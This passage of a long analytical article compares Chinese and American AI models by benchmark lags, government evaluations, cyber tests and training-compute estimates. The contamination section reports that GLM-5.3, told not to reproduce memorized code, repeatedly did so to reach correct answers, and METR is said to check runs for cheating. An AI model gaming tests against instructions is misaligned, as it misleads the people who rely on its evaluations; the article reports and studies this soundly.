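| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |

V3.2 scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and lower than o3 and o4-mini. Its lag is 8.2 months if counted from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last record-setting American model that it outscored, and 7.5 months if counted from April, when OpenAI released the first models to score higher than V3.2.

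Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had scored higher than V3.2 on this scale, with 145.28 in September. That score also lies between those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so China's lag on 1 December was about the same by either model.

The lag would have kept growing until China had a better model. On 27 January 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which Epoch later scored well above V3.2. The day before, the lag would have been 9.4 months, counting from April.

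The estimated lag depends on the dates used as well as the scores. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. If we date o3 by its announcement and assume the announced model was as capable as the released one, V3.2's lag rises from 7.5 months to more than 11.

The score is also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for V3.2 runs from 140.97 to 147.18. The first American model to score above the lower end was o1, which would put V3.2 eleven and a half months behind. At the upper end, V3.2 would score above o3, and the first American model ahead of it would be o3-pro (June 2025) or Grok 4, a lag of five or six months. So the lag, estimated at 7.5 to 8.2 months, could be anywhere from about five to nearly twelve.

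Even this range treats the American scores as exact, but the interval for o3 runs from 144.48 to 148.80 and overlaps heavily with V3.2's. The overlap doesn't mean the two models are equally likely to be better, because both scores come from the same calculation and their errors are correlated.

A model's score can also change when the model itself hasn't, because Epoch AI adds new results and repeats the calculation. By May 2026, Epoch had raised V3.2's score from 144.60 to 146.46, which put it ahead of Qwen3-Max. It had raised o3's score much less, to 147.27. V3.2 and o3 were now within a point of each other, so they would count as equal under the rule from Epoch's earlier analysis. The American frontier would then have moved past V3.2 only between June and August 2025, with o3-pro or GPT-5, and the lag would fall to about four to six months.

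### Nearest model or trend line

All these calculations compare a Chinese model with the nearest American ones. Apart from the one-point tolerance, they use only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether the scale has a meaningful zero or evenly spaced units. But developers release models at irregular intervals, so one early or late release can change the estimated lag by weeks or months.

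The alternative is to draw a trend line through each country's best models over time and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI drew such lines through its own scores and found that the American frontier tends to be roughly eight months ahead. Trend lines smooth out the timing of releases, but they depend on the units being evenly spaced, and they hide sudden changes of pace. If a Chinese company makes a breakthrough, it will look like a chance outlier until several more models perform as well.

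scaling01 used both methods for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. There was no published ECI yet, so scaling01 estimated one from a mix of Epoch's test results and Moonshot's own. The result was 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

| Scale | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 (best estimate 1.5) |
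| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Trend curves | 2.9 |
| Estimated ECI | Nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Estimated ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 |

The trend gives a longer lag on both scales because Kimi K3 was better than the Chinese trend predicted. The choice of scale affects the lag more than the choice of method. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of coding and agentic tasks, which Kimi K3 does well. The ECI also draws on tests like FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

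The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is less precise than it looks because it reflects only the release dates of the two nearest models. Comparing both ends of Kimi K3's interval with Epoch's May scores for American models gives a possible lag of about three to seven months. *On Kimi K3* similarly put the lag at no less than four months, with a median guess of six, without using an index.

Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro vary even more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) put it 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis scores, the smallest lag it found for any leading open-weight model. According to *A week of new models*, DeepSeek's technical report estimated three to six months, and CAISI estimated eight.

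The 2.2-month lag is measured from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first closed model to score as high as V4 Pro. On Epoch's scale, however, Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 three months earlier. If we treat V4 Pro as equal to Sonnet 4.6 but use Epoch's scores to decide when American models first reached that level, the lag rises to 5.2 months.

### Looking backward and looking forward

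All of these are backward-looking lags, and they can differ greatly from the time a country needs to catch up. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, the best Chinese model with an ECI score was DeepSeek-R1. The American frontier had passed R1's level in December 2024 with o1, so the backward-looking lag was about four months. But on Epoch's later scores, no Chinese model beat o3 until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3 came out, whereas a forecast based on the four-month lag would have put a Chinese o3 in August 2025.

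The backward-looking lag was short because o3 had just come out. This lag is a poor forecast whenever the leading country has just made a big jump. The trailing country's best model still matches the same older American model, so the lag doesn't change on the day of the jump, even though the gap in capability has grown.

For a forward-looking lag, scaling01 estimated the ECI of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that score on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90 per cent interval of about nine to fourteen months. Using Moonshot's own trend instead of the national one gives a lag of 8.6 months.

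These figures are measured from Anthropic's announcement in April, not from the day of the forecast. The projected date was a little under eight months away when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Both numbers are reasonable answers to "how far behind is China?", so a forward-looking lag is hard to interpret without its starting date.

The forecast also assumes that both countries' trends continue, and whether it shows Chinese models catching up depends on the index. Using the same method for both indices, scaling01 found that Chinese models would never catch up on the ECI but would overtake American models on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027. By late November 2026, the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index had instead grown, only partly because of new tests.

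In a December post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people who want American companies to slow down need a forecast of how the gap would develop if the slowdown happened. Some Chinese progress comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and some from American technology, for example through distillation. A single lag in months doesn't separate the two sources. A slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less new American technology to learn from, so they might not keep to their current trend.

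### Unreleased and withdrawn models

Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the company announced it only on 7 April and then gave access to roughly forty vetted partners. Ordinary users got a model of about the same capability on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI of 160.

Leaving out Mythos Preview didn't change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. Kimi K3 was more than five points below Mythos, and public models like GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro already established when American developers had reached Kimi's level. An unreleased model affects the score gap and the forward-looking lag immediately, but it affects the backward-looking lag only once a Chinese model catches up with it.

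If a Chinese model does reach this level on 7 March 2027, the lag will depend on which American date we count from.

| Starting point | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees can use Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 12.4 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 11.0 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 8.9 |

Anthropic would have finished training earlier still, but outsiders don't know the date. It is also uncertain whether the version employees had in February was the one Anthropic announced in April.

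The hidden part of the lead in this case is about three and a half months, the time between employees' first access and the release of Fable 5. It may be smaller, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, with an ECI of 159.35, on 23 April, which would put the public two months behind Anthropic's employees.

Dating American models by their first internal use makes sense only if Chinese models are dated the same way. Chinese developers presumably also use their models before releasing them, even if for a shorter time, so counting from an American company's internal use to a Chinese company's public release would overstate the lag.

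A government can also take a model off the market. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone, Hindustan Times reported. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the next day. Artificial Analysis rated Fable 5 about 17 per cent higher than GLM-5.2, but a comparison of the models available at the time would have shown a smaller gap. The backward-looking lag would have stayed the same, because GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was still available.

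### Why the open-weight lag is shorter

Epoch found a four-month lag for open-weight models between January and May 2026, much shorter than its seven-month average for Chinese models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

The main reason is probably the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. In the open-weight analysis, Epoch repeated its calculation many times with randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the repetitions. A model that is probably worse can still pass this test. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

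The score gap suggests an even longer lag. Epoch found an average difference of eight points between open-weight and closed models, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

The best open-weight model in this period was nearly always also the best Chinese one, so the distinction mattered little. In April it was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with an ECI of 151.60. The first American model to score more than a point higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. By Epoch's rule for Chinese models, the lag was therefore five months when Kimi K2.6 came out and a little over six by the end of May. CAISI later rated GLM-5.2, released in June, level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it.

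The distinction mattered more in earlier years. Between January 2023 and October 2025, open-weight models lagged by three months on average, partly because the American company Meta released strong ones. In July 2024, for example, its Llama 3.1-405B scored higher than Alibaba's best open-weight model.

By November 2026, Tom's Hardware had reported that Epoch found a gap in intelligence of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The source is almost certainly Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's cybersecurity index matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. That index includes many tests that the general index leaves out. The figure is close to Epoch's long-run average for Chinese models, but it describes how well GLM-5.3 can find and exploit software flaws, and the model's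 general lag could be longer or shorter.

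## Head-to-head tests by government institutes

A government institute can avoid the mixed test settings used in Epoch AI's index by running both countries' models itself. CAISI has published such comparisons since September 2025. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published its first, on computer security, in July 2026.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score. Z.ai recommends a prompt for math problems that asks GLM-5.2 for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI used this prompt in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. This drop is larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on any of CAISI's math tests.

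Tasks with many steps, such as fixing a bug, also require agent software, which passes the task to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Companies often build this software to suit their own models. CAISI runs every model in the same simple agent, which comes with UK AISI's testing toolkit, Inspect. This is fair, but most models probably score below their best. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets.

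A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and a token budget limits how much text a model may process on a task. CAISI allows 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and a million on some harder tests. Each token the model writes counts in full, and each new token it reads counts as 0.23. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so CAISI adds only 0.02 for each token read, including repeats. A model that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones, and reads 20 million in total with repeats uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens.

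Equal token budgets can cost very different amounts. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If testers equalized spending instead, V4 Pro could make about 70 attempts for each one by Opus.

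Many companies host open-weight models, and a host may compress a model or configure it badly. CAISI therefore downloads the Chinese models' weights and runs them on its own cloud servers. For GLM-5.2, it chose a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users.

CAISI checked for mistakes by repeating tests for which the developers had published scores, and its scores matched. It used the science test GPQA Diamond for V4 Pro, and added a high-school math competition for GLM-5.2. These tests would probably reveal a badly configured server, but they might miss a fault that appears only after hundreds of thousands of tokens, because the questions are short.

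American companies put filters around their models to block dangerous requests, such as those for help with hacking. CAISI tested versions of GPT-5.5 and of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 without these filters to measure the models' full abilities. These models' scores are therefore closer to what the companies can do in-house than to what their customers can use. CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models, American or Chinese.

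### The first comparisons in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every one. The gap was largest in software engineering and computer security, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

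Three months later, CAISI (2025) added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable Chinese model when it was released. The table gives some of the scores as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
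| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| SMT 2025 (math) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 |

Kimi K2 Thinking was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on SMT 2025, but 7.6 points behind it on another math test, OTIS-AIME 2025, and 33.5 points behind on Cybench. Even R1 was only about two points behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that was already too easy to separate the models. The Chinese models were weakest on tasks that take many steps with software tools.

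### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. It judged the model about as capable as GPT-5 and estimated its lag at eight months. V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's scale, 460 fewer than GPT-5.5.

Under the rounded rule that 200 points triple the odds, this 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12. CAISI's July report gives a more exact rule, ten times the odds for every 400 points, which makes the factor 10^(460/400), or about 14.

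This factor applies to a single task, and it shrinks in the average over a whole benchmark. Suppose a benchmark consists of equal numbers of hard, medium and easy tasks:

| Task | V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 43% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 99% |
| Average | 48% | 78% |

GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds of success on each task, but the odds calculated from the two averages differ only by a factor of about four. CAISI's results on the first three tests in the next table resemble this example. The scores are again percentages, and the last column is for GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested in July.

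| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 70.5 | 32 | 38.5 | 39.3 |
| PortBench (software) | 78.0 | 43.8 | 34.2 | 41.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 46 | 33 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81.0 | 73.6 | 7.4 | 75.3 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79.0 | 73.5 | 5.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 90.4 | 5.1 | 91.4 |
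| SMT 2025 (math) | 98.7 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 97.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (math) | 100.0 | 97.1 | 2.9 | 98.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 (math) | 96.4 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 95.5 |

V4 Pro's hacking score is an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the challenges.

If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. CAISI's 95 per cent interval for V4 Pro is plus or minus 28 points, only about two weeks of progress at that rate. The choice of tests affects the estimated lead far more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

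CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, whereas developers can choose which benchmarks to report after seeing the scores.

### GLM-5.2 and a change of tests

In July, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months and two fewer than V4 Pro's.

The two Chinese models scored similarly, though. GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher than V4 Pro on the hacking challenges, two points lower on PortBench, and within about two points of it on everything else.

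CAISI also changed the tests between the two evaluations. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5, and so no longer tested abstract reasoning. It added ExploitBench, a hacking test. Each of the five domains had counted for a fifth of the result in May, so removing one where a Chinese model had done badly could by itself shorten the measured lag. Some of the two months may therefore come from the change in tests. GLM-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-2 would help settle this.

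### Contamination and held-out tests

V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 34 behind on PortBench, although both measure software skills. SWE-bench Verified is public, and its 489 problems and their solutions come from 12 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so any model trained on a large part of the internet may have seen them. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the new version.

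GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified and about 4.5 times V4 Pro's on PortBench, so the ceiling on scores can't explain this difference.

An obvious possible explanation is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If DeepSeek's model had memorized some SWE-bench solutions, its score there would be too high, and PortBench would show its true level. But the results of the other models that CAISI ran on both tests complicate this explanation.

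| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same scores as V4 Pro on the public SWE-bench Verified and the private PortBench. Opus 4.8 scores 6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench. So a large drop from the public test to the private one is common among American models too. Either models from both countries are contaminated, or PortBench is harder and tests skills that only the strongest models have.

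The hacking results also suggest that the gap depends on the kind of task. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a public benchmark, yet V4 Pro was further behind on it than on either of the tests with unpublished questions. DeepSeek's report does not include CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2. A narrow choice of tests could therefore account for most of the difference between DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's of eight, even without contamination.

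CAISI's older results support this. V4 Pro scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, GPQA and two math tests than GPT-5 did in CAISI's 2025 tests (73.6 against 63.0 on SWE-bench Verified, for instance). If the test conditions were similar, V4 Pro ties with GPT-5 overall only because it does worse on the remaining tests. CAISI may have given models larger budgets in 2026, however, so the comparison is rough.

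A later Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, shows more direct evidence of memorization. The security research firm Irregular told the model not to reproduce computer code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Memorized code helped in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), though closed models have also used memorized code.

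The Israeli company A Security got a very different result when it tested models on web applications it had created with planted flaws, which no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run. They matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference between the two scores may be a single flaw. The test included no Anthropic models and covered only one kind of hacking. Even so, the Chinese models could hardly have done this well if their skills came mainly from memorized answers.

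Contamination probably raises some public scores, but the kind of task seems to explain more of V4 Pro's lag. Held-out tests are useful in both cases because a developer cannot train on them or leave out bad results.

### Computer security

UK AISI measures hacking skills with two kinds of test. One kind consists of narrow tasks that each require a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. The July comparison used 70 of these tasks. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight normally require an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

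GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out about four months earlier. UK AISI matched V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) used the same results to place V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was more than eight months older than V4 Pro. With so few models to compare against, a small difference in score can add weeks or months to the estimated lag.

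The other kind of test, a *cyber range*, is a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

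UK AISI concluded that the two best open-weight models, both Chinese, trailed frontier closed models by four to seven months. In earlier internal tests, it had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It used the same 70 tasks for both estimates, so the narrowing is probably real, though outsiders can't check the 2025 results.

CAISI reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2. Using mostly different tests, it also found the model's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either one alone.

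UK AISI warned that the narrower lag did not show whether Chinese developers could match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 soon gave the institutes a chance to examine this, but because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a few joint tests and did not estimate a lag in months (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Test | Best American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
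|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version and tries to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack the program. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had finished it in six and seven.

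CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 41 per cent on ExploitBench earlier in July. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and came out almost three months after GPT-5.5, so it was probably at least three months behind on this test. A more precise figure is hard to justify because two runs of the same model on this benchmark can differ by three points. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint test.

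Kimi K3's general scores were much closer to the frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data would have contained few examples of hacking skills. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the security lag is a poor guide to the general lag.

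Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, and CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking skills on 17 September. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI estimated a lag of about four months, compared with the six to seven months Barry found using Epoch AI's security index.

The results of Anthropic's own experiments are closer to CAISI's estimate. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Anthropic's Mythos in 14 per cent. If the Mythos model tested was the Mythos Preview that Anthropic announced in April, the lag is a little over four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its researchers warn in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards.

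Japan's AI Safety Institute published another government test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The comparison measures Z.ai's progress, but the company's lag behind American models also depends on how much those models improved in the same period.

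In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical, so the two fractions could exaggerate or hide the real gap between the models.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time horizons that Epoch AI compared with its index. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task, looks for runs in which the model cheated, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. GPT-5's is about two hours and 17 minutes.

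METR has measured only a few Chinese models. It added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some of Alibaba's Qwen models in June, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. According to PulseAugur's *METR*, an automatically written news summary, METR found that DeepSeek models from mid-2025 were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. That would be a lag of roughly six to nine months, but the source is weak.

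In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The new version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, includes no Chinese model, according to *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*. METR said that it has limited capacity and doesn't measure every notable model. Open-weight models take extra work because METR must find a hosting company that runs them correctly and keeps none of its private test data. Even with the new tasks, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

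*Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* uses the older curves to ask how often a Chinese model would have to try a task to match an American one. A model with a chance p of success on each attempt succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an American model succeeds at a task half the time, a Chinese model that succeeds 29 per cent of the time will match it if given two attempts. Two attempts were enough for most of the model pairs in the post, which makes the gap look small, especially as Chinese models are often cheaper.

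The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but METR's data suggest that they aren't. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50 to 58 per cent, while the formula predicts 75 per cent. Someone also has to recognize which attempt worked, which may be difficult on real projects without an automatic test.

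### Objections to the government tests

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for faulty tasks or see whether it favors some companies' models. In May CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description, but its July report described the test in only a few lines. CAISI can't publish the questions without ruining the test. It reports margins of error and commits to a list of benchmarks in advance, which makes deliberate distortion less likely but wouldn't expose a badly designed test. UK AISI's results are a useful check on CAISI's hacking tests, but PortBench has no similar check.

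CAISI's private test questions may also be more exposed to American companies than to Chinese ones. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the questions it gives those models leave its computers. There is no evidence that any company has trained on the questions. If an American company did, the American lead would look larger than it is.

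The institutes also spend little effort on getting the best out of open-weight models, and AISI says its tests probably underestimate them slightly as a result. Raising the token limits on the narrow tasks did not change which closed models were comparable to GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, so the limits weren't the problem there. Z.ai's math prompt suggests that good instructions can add several points. That wouldn't close a 34-point gap on PortBench, but it could easily move a model past a rival on UK AISI's tests and shorten its estimated lag by a month or more.

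Refusals could have a similar effect, because CAISI tested the Chinese models with refusals in place, and users can remove them from an open-weight model. They probably made little difference to the hacking scores. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, and UK AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

A different concern is that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules for chips. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap, with the Artificial Analysis index, which shows a steady one.

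The two charts could disagree even if neither is biased. CAISI's scale measures odds and has no upper limit, while Artificial Analysis averages scores that mostly have a maximum, so a growing difference in ability can look constant on its chart. CAISI's later findings also haven't consistently favoured American models. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven tests.

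It is unclear which result would suit the department, because a long lead would suggest that export controls are working, while a short one would strengthen the case for tightening them.

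## Estimating a model's training compute and cost

Training compute measures part of the resources used to achieve a model's performance, and some researchers use the difference in compute between the United States and China to predict how far behind China should be. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it by counting either the operations required or the chips that performed them.

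### Counting operations

During *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token. Making one prediction takes about two operations for every parameter (another word for weight), a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. This adds up to six operations per parameter and token:

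training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek later turned into R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

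Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10^24. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get an answer 18 times too high.

The formula covers only pretraining, so it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and the training software rewards good answers. The omission was small for V3 but can be large for newer reasoning models.

### Counting chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

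training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days, a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. An H800 can do about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed the chips would have done 9.9 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as the first method gives, so their utilisation was about 33 per cent.

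An outsider who knew only the chips and the hours would have to guess the utilisation. A guess between 30 and 50 per cent would give 3.0 to 5.0 × 10^24 operations, which is close enough for most purposes. Using the wrong number format would cause a larger error. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so combining the 8-bit speed with a utilisation of 33 per cent would double the estimate.

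When V3 came out, some people doubted that DeepSeek could have used so few chip-hours. A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B helps to check this. Willison noted in *deepseek v3* that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, for about the same number of tokens. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so the operations formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, also 11 times V3's total. DeepSeek's chip-hours are therefore about what one would expect from its model's design. Nearly all of the saving comes from using 37 billion parameters for each token instead of 405 billion.

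### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.6 million. It published this number with V3 in December 2024, and it became famous when R1 came out a month later. Many people took it for the whole cost of building a model that could compete with OpenAI's.

DeepSeek had warned against this reading in its paper, which says that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* therefore blames the public reaction, not DeepSeek, for the misunderstanding. The figure also leaves out salaries, and it uses a hypothetical rent of $2 per chip-hour instead of the price of buying chips. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a full year at that rate would cost $36 million, so even a company with no other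 chips would spend more than six times the published figure.

R1 cost more than V3 because DeepSeek added reinforcement learning. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in the journal Nature that this stage had cost $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. Adding the cost of V3 gives a total of $5.9 million for R1. The reinforcement learning took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3, but Epoch AI's estimate for R1 (4.0 × 10^24) is 18 per cent higher than its estimate for V3. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 may therefore be about a tenth too high, which hardly matters when other models in its table differ by a factor of a hundred.

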